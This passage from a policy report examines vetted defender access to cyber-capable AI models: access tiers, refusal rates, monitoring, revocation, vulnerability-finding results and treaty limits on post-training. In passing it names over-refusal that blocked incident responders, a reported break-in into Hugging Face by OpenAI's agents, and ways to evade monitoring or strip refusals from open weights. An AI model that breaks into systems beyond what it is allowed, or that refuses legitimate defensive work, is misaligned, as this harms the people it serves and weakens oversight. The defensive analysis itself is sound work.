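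Past work also cannot show that the next target has consented. In-house and government red teams (groups that attack their own organisation's systems to test them) must confirm that someone with authority over the systems has approved each test in advance. OpenAI allows Daybreak users to test only systems they own or have explicit permission to test. Such rules help the developer hold a dishonest user to account afterwards, but at the time the developer has to rely on the user's honesty.

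Some applicants may fail for reasons outside their control. The factors listed in the October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* include the legal environment in which an organisation operates and the risk that someone could compel it to hand over its access. An honest hospital supplier might therefore fail because of the country it operates in. Anthropic is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers.

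The testing firm needs one more approval, because an ordinary grant covers only work on its own systems. To serve hospitals, it must register a managed service, in which its staff operate the model and clients receive only finished results that staff have reviewed. Anthropic aims to decide on such services within about a week. OpenAI also excludes customer work from ordinary Daybreak access, but it lets approved partners build its models into security products and managed services through a separate programme.

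Waiting times vary widely by tier. Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access within two days and on Red Team Access within two weeks, though high demand has slowed Red Team decisions. It sets no target for Specialized Access, the highest tier, where it reviews every organisation in depth with the US government. Applicants who qualify for a lower tier can use it while they wait for a decision on a higher one.

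### Tiers, models and refusals

Once a developer approves an applicant, it enforces that decision with three kinds of technical control, which the 2025 framework for differential access groups as authentication, capability controls and monitoring. When an approved user sends a request, the developer's server first checks the login and its permissions. Capability controls then determine which model answers, what tools it can use and which requests it refuses. The developer also monitors exchanges between the user and the model for misuse.

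The controls cover tools because a model that can run programs and reach a network can do much more than one that only writes text. Refusals can come from the model itself, because of post-training, or from separate classifiers that screen requests and answers. A developer can switch off a classifier for one customer instantly, but changing what the model itself refuses usually takes more training.

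*Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (OpenAI, 2026) reports how often the company's models responded to advanced requests, such as chaining several exploits together or getting around a login. GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's main model at the time, responded to 1.5% of them. With Daybreak Blue, which removed the filters outside the model, the figure rose only to 2.0%. GPT-5.6-Cyber, built on the same model with extra training in security work and in refusing less, responded to 95.0%. The earlier GPT-5.5-Cyber responded to 57.3%.

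OpenAI chose requests that are risky even by the standards of security work, so the 2% doesn't measure how useful Blue is for ordinary defence. The test also counts responses whether or not the exploits in them work. A more permissive model is not always better for a defender. In a separate test of finding and reporting vulnerabilities, GPT-5.6-Cyber did worse than GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI attributes to its shorter and less detailed reports.

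The comparison between 2% and 95% is the important one for a training halt. Switching off filters needs no training, so it would be possible under any halt that permits inference, but in this case it barely changed what the model would do for an advanced tester. The large gain came with post-training. If a halt began before a developer had made a permissive version of its best model, and the rules forbade post-training, vetted testers might have access to the strongest model in the world and still meet refusals in the work they most need it for. This is an inference from one company's test, and the problem would be smaller for a developer that trained its main model to refuse less and relied more on filters.

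The rules at the end of November and the start of December 2026 gave these options:

| Access | Who can apply | Work it is meant for | Strongest model and its safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, standard | No approval needed | Reviewing and patching code | GPT-6.2 Astra with standard safeguards |
| Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organisations | Malware analysis, incident response, checking patches | GPT-6.2 Astra with standard safeguards; fewer refusals on some older or smaller models |
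| Daybreak Red | Organisations | Authorised attacks and advanced vulnerability research | GPT-6.2 Astra with fewer refusals; GPT-6 Cyber after a separate approval |
| Anthropic, standard | No approval needed | Reviewing code, patching known flaws, sorting alerts | Claude Fable 5.2 with strong safeguards |
| Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Malware analysis, incident response, confirming vulnerabilities | Claude Mythos 5.2 with safeguards adjusted to the tier |
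| Red Team Access | Organisations, up to 75 users each | Penetration testing and writing exploits | The same model with safeguards adjusted to the tier |
| Specialized Access | Organisations, up to 25 users each | Attack tests on systems such as power grids and interbank transfers | The same model with safeguards adjusted to the tier |

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains that GPT-6 Astra is rated "Critical" because, with the right tools and access, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI released the model in stages in September, starting with a small group whose members it declined to name. It planned to watch how the model performed in that group before widening access (Fortune, 2026). Paying customers were due to get the model within days, but without its most powerful cyber capabilities.

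Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached the public faster. *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026) reports that OpenAI released it on November 17 to subscribers and software developers. Anyone willing to pay can now use OpenAI's strongest general model, and vetting mainly lets an organisation use it with fewer restrictions. The same is true of Anthropic, because Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are one model under two names. The defenders' lead with these models depends on the safeguards that restrict everyone else, because an attacker who gets around them already has access to the model.

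GPT-6 Cyber, which outperforms GPT-6 Astra on most security tasks, is closer to the original idea of restricted access. *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model* (Shao, 2026) describes a launch limited to a small number of Daybreak Red customers, with the rest to follow over several weeks. Shao adds that Google now offers vetted defenders its frontier model, Gemini 4 Argon, without cyber guardrails.

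Daybreak Blue has become less useful for the newest models. It reduces refusals on GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Sol, but on GPT-6.2 Astra its members get the same safeguards as the public. On GPT-6 Astra, they get fewer refusals only if their organisation also has approval for Daybreak Red. Many Blue members must therefore choose between a weaker model that refuses less and a stronger one that may refuse. Individuals are worst off because they can't apply for Red.

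In April Anthropic's programme was narrower than OpenAI's, but under the current published rules it appears broader for individuals. An independent researcher with a paid Claude subscription can apply for Mythos 5.2 with adjusted safeguards, while one approved for Daybreak Blue gets OpenAI's newest model only with standard safeguards. It is unclear from the rules which researcher can do more, because neither company publishes directly comparable refusal rates for these models.

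In every tier, Anthropic forbids mass destruction of data, denial-of-service attacks (flooding a system so that it stops working), extortion and physical damage. Approved users still have some requests refused by mistake. Anthropic loosens only its cyber safeguards for them, so a penetration tester gets no extra help with dangerous biology.

Both companies also try to keep extra permissions from spreading inside an approved organisation. Daybreak is off by default, and an administrator has to enable it for particular users or projects. If an Anthropic customer exceeds the user limit of a higher tier, all its workspaces lose the special access until the customer is back within the limit. Anthropic's rule protects against careless sharing, but one administrator's mistake could interrupt an entire team's work.

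### Monitoring

Vetting happens once, or at best occasionally, but an honest user can turn dishonest at any time, so the developer keeps watching for misuse. At the February launch, OpenAI used classifiers to look for suspicious activity. Anthropic's programme requires by default that people be able to review what its automated systems flag, which means keeping customers' data for a time.

Retaining users' requests and answers can conflict with the confidentiality that security firms promise their clients, as IAPS foresaw. Some customers have zero-data-retention contracts, which bar the developer from keeping these records. In April, Anthropic's *Cyber Use Case*, the application form for its programme, excluded such customers. By July, Anthropic let some of them apply if they set up a separate workspace with retention switched on. Organisations that already have an exemption for Fable or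 Mythos can now use the programme internally without retention, and Anthropic is preparing an option to store the records in cloud systems that the customer controls.

OpenAI had the same difficulty. Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers* reported in April that OpenAI might limit zero data retention for its more permissive models, especially on other companies' platforms, where it can see less of who is using the model and why. Customers who want to use GPT-6 Cyber without data retention must now set up a system called Private Safety Processing and send requests from approved network addresses.

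If the developer keeps records of requests, attackers may try to steal them. Requests from the world's best security teams could include exploits for flaws that are still unpatched, and a thief could use these without access to the model. The risk would grow during a long halt if defenders found flaws faster than they could patch them. This is an inference, and none of these companies has reported such a theft.

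Monitoring works best against obvious misuse, such as a request to attack a bank without its consent. It can't show who owns code that a user has copied onto their own machine, or what happens to an exploit after the session ends. A patient attacker can also split a job into parts that look harmless and do some of them with another model.

A vetted-access program needs to monitor the model as well as the user. OpenAI acknowledges that reduced safeguards increase the risk from misaligned models, and encourages Daybreak customers to use a mode in which a separate review can block an agent's risky actions before they happen. It also advises them to keep security agents away from the open internet and sensitive live systems. That advice may be hard for a hospital to follow if it wants to test the live systems its patients depend on.

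Monitoring could still improve during a halt. Classifiers are usually much smaller than the models they monitor, and the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would leave small training runs unrestricted. Developers could probably keep updating their classifiers as attackers found ways past them, even if they could not retrain the main model.

### Withdrawing access

Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at any time, at its sole discretion, if it sees activity that breaks its policies. Serving customers without permission is one ground for removal. Anyone who isn't approved can use the public models in the meantime and reapply after seven days, so an honest applicant who provided too little evidence can try again fairly soon.

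The developer can revoke a user's access because the model's weights stay on servers controlled by the developer or a partner cloud company. It can block a single account within moments, and it can also tighten the safeguards for everyone else.

Someone who receives the weights can run the model without the classifiers and use post-training to remove the developer's refusals. They can also copy the weights, and the developer will have no record of what any copy does. A contract might require them to delete the weights, and a court might punish them if they don't, but the developer has no technical way to disable the model. If one approved defender in a hundred turned out to be a criminal, a hosted programme could revoke that person's access, but someone who had been given the weights could keep using the model indefinitely.

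When a cloud platform hosts a model, customers still don't get the weights, but the developer may see less of how they use the model. Amazon's Bedrock service, for example, doesn't yet support the human review that Anthropic normally requires, so Anthropic offers the programme there only to customers with an exemption from data retention.

Even when a model is fully hosted, withdrawing access can't take back exploits that the user has already written or their knowledge of flaws that remain unpatched. It also can't undo distillation, in which someone uses a model's answers to train another model. Withdrawal does stop further use, so it matters most when monitoring catches the misuse early.

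Hosted access also leaves honest defenders dependent on the developer. When Anthropic disabled two models in June after a government directive, its security customers lost access through no fault of their own. Developers may retire models for commercial reasons too. OpenAI will remove GPT-5.5-Cyber from its API in February 2027 and is telling users to move to a newer model. During a halt, there might be no newer model available. A rule meant to preserve defenders' access would then need to require developers to keep their best models running, which the halt proposals discussed earlier don't do. Defenders who had the weights would not have this problem, and could also run the model in a plant with no internet connection.

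### When safeguards stop a defender

Incident responders read attackers' code and reconstruct how a break-in worked, so their requests can look much like an attacker's. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, its responders reportedly asked commercial models for help, met refusals, and turned to GLM 5.2, an open-weight model. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) noted in August that many other defenders were also meeting high refusal rates across frontier models.

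If the report is right, the refusals delayed the responders during an emergency and gave the public no obvious protection, because an attacker could download GLM 5.2 as easily as the responders could. The companies whose models refused also lost any chance to monitor the work. An open-weight model has a further advantage for responders, because a team that runs it on its own machines does not have to send evidence from the break-in to another company.

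One case is not enough to tell how often safeguards fail defenders in this way, or whether vetting would have prevented it here. In June, OpenAI's rules already listed malware analysis as a use of trusted access, so a team that had enrolled beforehand might have got the help it needed. But the model itself might still have refused, as happened with nearly all the advanced requests from Daybreak Blue users in OpenAI's August test.

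Defenders could still fall back on open-weight models during a training halt, since nobody can recall the weights. Those models might not be good enough to respond to a difficult break-in, though, and a team would have to pass the checks before using a stronger, restricted model. A two-day wait for Defense Access is short for a routine application but long when an intruder is inside a hospital's network, so organisations that may need such a model in an emergency have good reason to apply beforehand.

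## What restricted models have found, and what a model that stops improving can still find

Vetting is worth its delays only if restricted models find flaws that public ones would miss. The best-documented case is Project Glasswing, whose partners began using Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 on some of the world's most widely used software.

### Glasswing's first results

On May 22, Anthropic reported that the roughly 50 partners had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities of high or critical severity in their own software after one month. Anthropic had also spent a few months scanning more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and reuse. It reported that this scan produced 23,019 candidate vulnerabilities, 6,202 of which the model rated high or critical.

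The partners' total is hard to check because the partners assessed their own findings and Anthropic gave no common standard for severity. Outsiders could also examine few of the cases, because people who find a flaw customarily keep it secret for 90 days, or until about 45 days after a patch if one comes sooner. The total averages about 200 serious flaws per partner, which fits Anthropic's statement that most of them found hundreds.

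The open-source scan is better evidence because people other than the finders reviewed part of it. Six independent security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic itself, assessed 1,752 of the 6,202 candidates that the model had rated high or critical:

| Reviewers' verdict | Candidates | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Real, and high or critical | 1,094 | 62.4% |
| Real, but less serious | 493 | 28.1% |
| Not confirmed as real | 165 | 9.4% |

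In total, 90.6% were real, so the model was good at telling real flaws from imaginary ones, but it overrated the severity of almost a third of the real ones. Anthropic applies the 62.4% to all 6,202 candidates and estimates that the scan has found nearly 3,900 serious flaws. This estimate assumes that the reviewed candidates are typical. Anthropic doesn't describe them as a random sample, and if reviewers began with the most convincing reports, the true number is lower. The 90.6% also doesn't cover the 16,817 candidates that the model rated medium or low, or the flaws it missed.

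One confirmed flaw was in wolfSSL, a cryptography library that billions of devices use. The model wrote an exploit that would let an attacker forge certificates, the digital documents that prove a website's identity. The attacker could then run a fake bank website that looked legitimate to visitors. The library's maintainers have since patched the flaw.

Cloudflare, which carries and protects traffic for many websites, used the model to find 2,000 bugs in its most important systems, 400 of them of high or critical severity. Its team considered the model's false alarm rate better than that of human testers. Mozilla, which also tested the model, found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in version 150 of its Firefox browser. That was more than ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier public model.

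Anthropic was still using the figure of 10,000 when it expanded the programme in June. Later numbers cover the industry as a whole. Martin reported in September that software makers had been issuing patches at record rates since June (*AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, 2026). In November, the head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said that the Linux kernel project alone had patched more than a thousand vulnerabilities in a month (Martin, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, 2026). Discoveries had clearly not stopped after half a year. But developers released several stronger models during that time, so these numbers can't show how long Mythos Preview alone would have kept finding flaws.

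### What the restricted model added

Finding a flaw and writing an exploit for it are different skills. Epoch AI, a group that tracks AI progress, reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) and concluded that Mythos Preview was a large advance in writing exploits but that its practical advantage in finding flaws is unclear.

Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) into one index of exploit writing. Mythos Preview scored about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Some earlier comparisons found the two models roughly equal, partly because they used a weaker, unfinished version of Mythos Preview and partly because both models scored near the maximum on older tests.

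A newer test, ExploitBench, shows the gap better. Each model gets a description of one of 41 real flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs websites' code. It earns points for each of 16 increasingly serious things it does with the flaw, up to running code of its own choice. Mythos Preview also succeeded much more often than the public model Claude Opus 4.8 on CyScenarioBench, which requires an attack from start to finish (29.2% of attempts, compared with 16.6%).

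No comparable test exists for finding flaws in source code, because the best models already score close to the maximum on the available ones. Epoch AI instead counted the high and critical vulnerabilities published by 21 well-known organisations. The count was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. However, Glasswing came with up to $100 million in credits for Anthropic's models, so the partners were also searching much harder than before. Mosk's comparison of firms with and without early access helps to separate the effect of access from industry-wide trends, but it also can't separate the model's skill from the extra effort.

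There is good evidence that public models could already find many flaws. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* describes Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, as a notable jump in its own right. Business customers used the public Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in the three weeks after Anthropic launched a scanning tool for them. AISLE, a security startup, says even some small open-weight models can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic used to showcase Mythos Preview. This is weaker evidence, because recognising a flaw that someone has already located is much easier than finding it in a large program.

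The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, had already run several AI scanners on its code before they tried Mythos Preview, which found one low-severity vulnerability and raised four false alarms. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that it found more advanced problems than the earlier tools had. Epoch AI takes this result as a sign that earlier models had already found whatever Mythos Preview would have. But curl is also one of the most thoroughly audited programs in the world, so it may have had few flaws left.

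Mozilla's experience suggests the opposite. Opus 4.6 had already searched Firefox, presumably leaving fewer easy flaws to find, yet Mythos Preview found over ten times as many as Opus 4.6 had. Mozilla's team may also have spent more and had more practice by then, so the increase can't be attributed to the model alone. Mythos Preview did not find entirely new kinds of vulnerability, though Mozilla rated it as good as elite human researchers.

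Epoch AI thinks the model's main advantage in finding flaws is probably that it raises fewer false alarms and better judges which flaws matter. It can test a suspected flaw by trying to exploit it, which filters out many mistakes before a person sees them. To confirm 900 flaws, reviewers would have to read 1,000 reports if 90% of them were real, but 1,800 if only half were.

Nobody seems to have published a fair comparison of Mythos Preview and the best public model. Such a test would give both models the same code, surrounding software and budget. The code should be new to both and contain some planted flaws, so that researchers can count what each model misses. Reviewers who don't know which model wrote a report would confirm the findings and record how long each took. The researchers should then repeat the test with larger budgets. If the public model catches up when it gets ten times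 as much computing power, defenders can largely make up for not having the restricted model by spending more. If it levels off below Mythos Preview's total, some flaws require a more capable model. The results would be especially useful for planning a halt, when defenders could spend more on running their best model but couldn't get a better one.

### Getting more from a fixed model

No long halt has happened, so any estimate of what a fixed model could achieve during one has to rely on how people use models today. The weights would stay the same, but defenders could still improve almost everything around them.

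The simplest improvement is to let the model work longer. A model that can generate more tokens, which are short pieces of text, can read more code, test more suspected flaws and recover from mistakes. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has let recent models use up to 100 million tokens in its simulated attacks. Weaker models stop benefiting from extra tokens much sooner. Epoch AI notes that the performance of GPT-4o, a 2024 model, stopped improving well before the limit of 10 million tokens. Longer runs therefore help most when the model is already good enough to make steady progress.

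Better software around the model can direct that effort. Anthropic offers qualifying security teams the software that it and its partners used with Mythos Preview. The software maps a codebase, starts several copies of the model to search different parts of it, sorts their findings and writes reports. Another tool works out which parts an attacker would most want to reach, so the model searches those first. Developers could keep refining such tools throughout a halt without changing the model's weights.

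Defenders can also give the model information that attackers lack. The owner of a commercial program can provide its source code, design documents and a test copy of the system, while an attacker usually has only the finished product. Staff can tell the model which servers matter most and which alarms have proved false. This advantage disappears for open-source code, since attackers can read it too.

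Repeated scans help because a model's output is partly random, so it may miss a flaw in one scan and find it in the next. Test results can hide this variation. OpenAI, for instance, counts one of its simulated attacks as solved if any of 16 attempts succeeds. That is a reasonable measure of what a patient attacker could do, but it gives little indication of how likely a single attempt is to succeed.

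Computing may also get cheaper, though a halt would end the training of new models, which is one of the main sources of savings. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* describes AISI tests in which newly trained open-weight models equalled older closed models at a much lower running cost. During a halt, further savings would have to come from cheaper chips and more efficient ways of running existing weights.

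The largest gain might come from using the model in more places. Anthropic's scan covered just over 1,000 projects, a small part of the world's software, and many weaknesses are not in a program's code. In *The Defender's Window*, Brockman, OpenAI's president, describes asking the public GPT-5.6 Sol to examine his simple personal website. In about 15 minutes it reported 13 issues, including settings that let strangers forge email from his address and an unencrypted connection between two of the services hosting the site. It then spent an hour fixing them. Many of the 13 probably weren't exploitable on their own, but the example suggests that an existing model could do a lot for organisations that have never had a proper security review.

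A fixed model can also prevent flaws that it would struggle to find. Glasswing partners already use Mythos Preview to check new code before release, and Anthropic suggests using such models to rewrite old programs in memory-safe languages. These languages block errors such as the overlong name that overwrites neighbouring memory. A successful rewrite removes most errors of that kind, including ones that no scan has detected. Brockman expects models to help prove mathematically that programs meet their security requirements. Rewriting programs and proving them secure both take more work than scanning, but a long halt would give defenders time to do it.

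### Why the returns fall

Each new scan finds fewer new flaws because earlier scans have already found the easy ones. If one scan has a chance *p<sub>i</sub>* of finding flaw *i*, the chance that at least one of *n* independent scans finds it is 1 − (1 − *p<sub>i</sub>*)<sup>*n*</sup>. As *n* grows, this gets close to 100% for any flaw the model has a fair chance of noticing, but it stays at zero if *p<sub>i</sub>* is zero.

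Suppose a large program contains 1,000 flaws. Each scan has a 50% chance of finding any one of 300 easy flaws, a 5% chance of finding any one of 300 hard flaws, and no chance of finding the other 400. On these invented numbers, the expected results are:

| Scans | Flaws found in total | Average new flaws per scan since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 165 | 165 |
| 10 | 420 | 28 |
| 50 | 577 | 4 |
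| 100 | 598 | 0.4 |

If the developers patch everything found in 50 scans, only 23 of the flaws this model can find remain. An attacker who then runs the same model once should expect to find about one of them, though an attacker who also runs it 50 times would find most of them. It would therefore be a serious mistake to stop after one or two scans because the model has already checked the code, or to continue for years at full expense when better tools or a different model might find more.

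Better software around a model can raise its chances of finding some flaws, and may let it find a few of the 400 that were invisible to it. A different model of similar strength can also help because it may miss different flaws. Under a worldwide halt, defenders could still combine models from several developers if the developers allowed it.

Developers would keep writing new code during the halt. Suppose it adds 100 flaws each year in the same proportions. The model could eventually find about 60 of them, and checking each change before release would cost much less than scanning the whole program again. The other 40 would accumulate. After ten years, the 400 flaws that the model couldn't find would have grown to 800, unless people found some of them or developers replaced the code. A stronger model released at the end of the halt would then have twice as many to find. Rewriting old code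 and designing new programs more securely would slow this growth, so they deserve a larger share of defenders' effort the longer a halt lasts.

### What a stronger model could still add

AISI's tests give the clearest evidence of a limit that more effort might not overcome. Its cyber ranges are simulated computer networks that a model has to break into without human help. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* found a significant improvement on these multi-step attacks. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network.

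AISI later built harder ranges in consultation with the NCSC. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes the hardest, Zero Energy, as an enterprise network whose design had been through a security review. AISI deliberately left no way in, so a model had to discover a route that the designers had not planned. In December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that both Astra models had succeeded in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never had. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) gives the number of runs, and *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* gives the figures for the older ranges:

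| Range | Model | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, earlier version | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower, an industrial control system | Mythos Preview, later version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed; an infrastructure fault stopped another |
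| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

The difference on Zero Energy is too large to be luck, but the test favoured the attacker. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. The model's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing. Its twelve successes show that it can reliably break into this one network, but they don't show that it could break into any company. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the NCSC still responded to the result by telling organisations to reassess their resilience now.

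In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, compared GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on a wider range of targets. The models had to find and exploit unknown flaws in real software and hardware. Astra solved 63% of the easy challenges to Sol's 14%, and 39% of the hard ones to Sol's 17%. Neither model solved any in the hardest category, "Elite". On CyScenarioBench, Astra's average success rate was 59% and Sol's was 27%.

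More attempts could make up for Sol's weakness only if it has some chance of solving the challenges it fails at first. If each attempt at any hard challenge had an independent 17% chance of success, three attempts would succeed about 43% of the time, slightly above Astra's result. If Sol always solved the same 17% of challenges and never the rest, extra attempts would achieve nothing. Its actual performance is probably somewhere between these two cases. On Zero Energy, Sol showed no sign of a small but useful chance of success, although a much larger budget or better surrounding software might have given it one.

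A stronger model can also reveal that flaws defenders already know about are more dangerous than they thought. Cloudflare and Palo Alto Networks, a security company, both found that Mythos Preview could combine several low-severity bugs into a serious attack. A weaker model might find each bug but rate it as minor, and its users might reasonably leave them all unpatched. During a halt, defenders would risk leaving bugs unpatched that only a future model could recognise as dangerous in combination.

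What defenders can do with AI during a halt therefore depends heavily on when training stops. If training had stopped in the summer of 2026 with GPT-5.6 Sol as the strongest model, defenders would have had no demonstrated way to use AI to break into a network like Zero Energy and learn how to secure it. If it stopped in December, they would have the Astra models but would still be unable to solve the "Elite" challenges with them. A later halt gives defenders a better tool, but it also leaves a more dangerous model for someone to steal or misuse.

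### Whether tuning a model for defenders counts as training

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues has detailed rules on post-training, which would cover versions tuned for defenders, such as GPT-5.4-Cyber. It defines a training run as any process that optimises a model's parameters, including fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Any training of a model that existed before the treaty counts as post-training and has its own limit of 10^23 operations, a tenth of the limit for new models. The computing that went into the original model doesn't count towards it. The effect on defensive work would be roughly this:

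| Change to an existing model | Changes the weights? | Status under the draft |
|---|---|---|
| Switching off separate filters | No | Allowed if running the model is allowed |
| Better prompts or surrounding software | No | Apparently allowed |
| Post-training below 10^22 operations | Yes | Allowed without approval |
| Post-training between 10^22 and 10^23 | Yes | Allowed with approval and monitoring |
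| Post-training above 10^23 | Yes | Banned without an exemption |

Scher and colleagues estimate that 16 H100 chips could perform 10^22 operations in about a week. A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so 10^22 operations would be enough to train a model that uses 100 billion parameters at a time on about 17 billion tokens of examples. That is probably plenty to make a model refuse less, since refusing is mostly a behaviour that the developer added late in training.

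Teaching a model new security skills by reinforcement learning could take much more computing. The model has to attempt long tasks many times, and generating those attempts takes about another two operations per parameter for each token. If a typical attempt took a million tokens, 10^22 operations would cover about 12,500 attempts, and 10^23 would cover 125,000. A developer might do useful work within these limits, but it couldn't do the largest training runs it would otherwise choose. OpenAI does not appear to have published how much computing GPT-5.4-Cyber took, so its row in the table is unknown.

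Inspectors from both the United States and China would have to be present for any training run above 10^22 operations and approve it in writing. The developer would have to show them its code and data and use only methods from an approved list. Inspectors from one country would in effect be approving a better hacking tool for the other country's security teams. The body that administers the treaty could also exempt activities it considers safe, though either country could veto an exemption. The examples of such activities include safety evaluations and medical technology but not cyber defence.

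Anyone with an open-weight model and a few chips could also use the unmonitored allowance for small training runs to remove the model's refusals or train it on attacks. Scher and colleagues accept that people will keep using such models, and they aim only to prevent large modifications. Defenders would benefit from the same allowance, but it would give them an advantage over attackers only if they started with a stronger model.

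The same limits would apply to training that strengthens a model's safeguards. In OpenAI's tests, new training methods helped GPT-6 Astra refuse 91.5% of attempts to trick it into giving forbidden cyber assistance, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

The draft seems to let defenders improve prompts, since its definition of the methods used to create frontier models excludes those that don't change a model's parameters. But Scher and colleagues worry that major innovations in using inference could make existing models much more dangerous with little warning. If the software around an old model became good enough to give it the abilities of a new one, governments would have a strong reason to restrict that software too. Such restrictions would become more likely as defenders' methods improved.

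Companies have paused different parts of training. Anthropic's delay covers the pretraining of its next model, so it would not by itself stop the company from tuning a current model for defenders. OpenAI's two-week pause in August covered some reinforcement learning, a common way to teach a model security skills, so it could have delayed that kind of tuning.

A developer could avoid most of these problems by finishing its defensive versions before a halt begins, but a halt triggered by a failed safety test might not leave enough time. OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber about two months after GPT-6 Astra.

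## From a reported flaw to a released patch

A model's report of a flaw protects nobody until someone releases a patch, however well the developer has tuned the model for defence. On August 19, 2026, the security company Wiz used Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-5.6 Sol to find a vulnerability in PHP, the programming language behind many of the world's websites. Within two days, Wiz had confirmed that an attacker could run their own code on sites built with Drupal or WordPress without logging in. According to the timeline reproduced by Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about AI, Wiz reported its findings on August 24, PHP's security team acknowledged them and began work on a fix on September 21, and patches came out on October 21. The patches came 58 days after the report, and almost half of that time passed before work on the fix began.

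### Where work piles up

The most detailed public figures on these steps come from Anthropic's scan of open-source software. Suppose a Claude model reports that a damaged picture can make an image library write outside its own memory. An outside security firm first tries to reproduce the problem. If the flaw is real, the firm rates its severity and writes a private report for the maintainers, who run the project and decide what goes into its code. The maintainers then usually have 90 days before the details become public.

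The maintainers must decide whether the flaw matters for the way people use the library. The patch may be a single line that rejects the damaged picture, but it must still accept the valid pictures that other programs depend on. The same mistake may also appear elsewhere in the code. Careful maintainers run the project's existing tests, add one for this flaw, and repeat the work for each older version they support. Then they release the new version, usually with an advisory to install it.

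The dashboard that Anthropic (2026) updated on November 2 shows how many flaws had reached each stage:

| Stage | Flaws |
|---|---|
| Candidates from Claude models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers after review | 1,862 |
| Reported to maintainers directly, without that review | 3,225 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
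| Patched, as far as Anthropic knows | 629 |

The firms had reviewed only about a sixth of the candidates. Most confirmed flaws had not been sent to maintainers through this route. Some were duplicates, but Anthropic says it is also holding many confirmed flaws that it lacks the capacity to report. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), the company considers both a flaw's severity and the maintainers' existing workload when it contacts them.

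Some maintainers ask for direct reports because they want to see findings sooner. These reports may include false alarms, and the maintainers have to check the findings themselves.

More accurate models don't necessarily reduce this work, because a maintainer can close a false report once they recognise it but still has to patch a real flaw. Willison quotes Daniel Stenberg, the lead developer of curl, who wrote in April that AI-generated junk had given way to a flood of ordinary security reports, many of them "really good". He was spending hours a day on them.

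### How many flaws get patched

By May 22, 2026, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws to 281 open-source projects and knew of 97 patches, about 6%. Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, copied these totals from the company's dashboard to a security mailing list. The text of Anthropic's update that day covers only flaws rated high or critical. The company had reported 530 of these, and maintainers had patched 75, or 14%. Subtracting these from the totals leaves 22 patches for the other 1,066 reports, about 2%, so maintainers appear to have dealt with the serious flaws first.

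A count taken this early understates how many flaws maintainers will eventually repair. If a company reports 100 flaws a week for ten weeks and each takes exactly eight weeks to patch, maintainers will have patched only 200 of the 1,000 by the end of the tenth week, although they will eventually patch them all. Anthropic pointed out that most of its reports were still within the 90-day window. It also misses some patches because maintainers don't always announce them. But it also acknowledged a real shortage of capacity, and some maintainers had asked it to send reports more slowly.

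Anthropic's estimate that a serious flaw takes two weeks to patch is probably too low. An average like this normally covers only flaws that already have a patch, so in May it would have left out the slowest repairs.

By November the share had doubled from 6% to 12%, with 629 patches for 5,087 reported flaws in 680 projects. The May and November counts are not strictly comparable, because Anthropic says the later one includes findings from other Claude models and that it has removed many duplicates. Even if all 629 patches fixed flaws that Anthropic had reported by May 22, maintainers would have patched only 39% of those flaws after more than five months. The true share is almost certainly lower, because some patches must have fixed flaws reported later. The May share was low partly because maintainers had had little time, but most of the early reports still had no known patch long after the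 90 days had passed.

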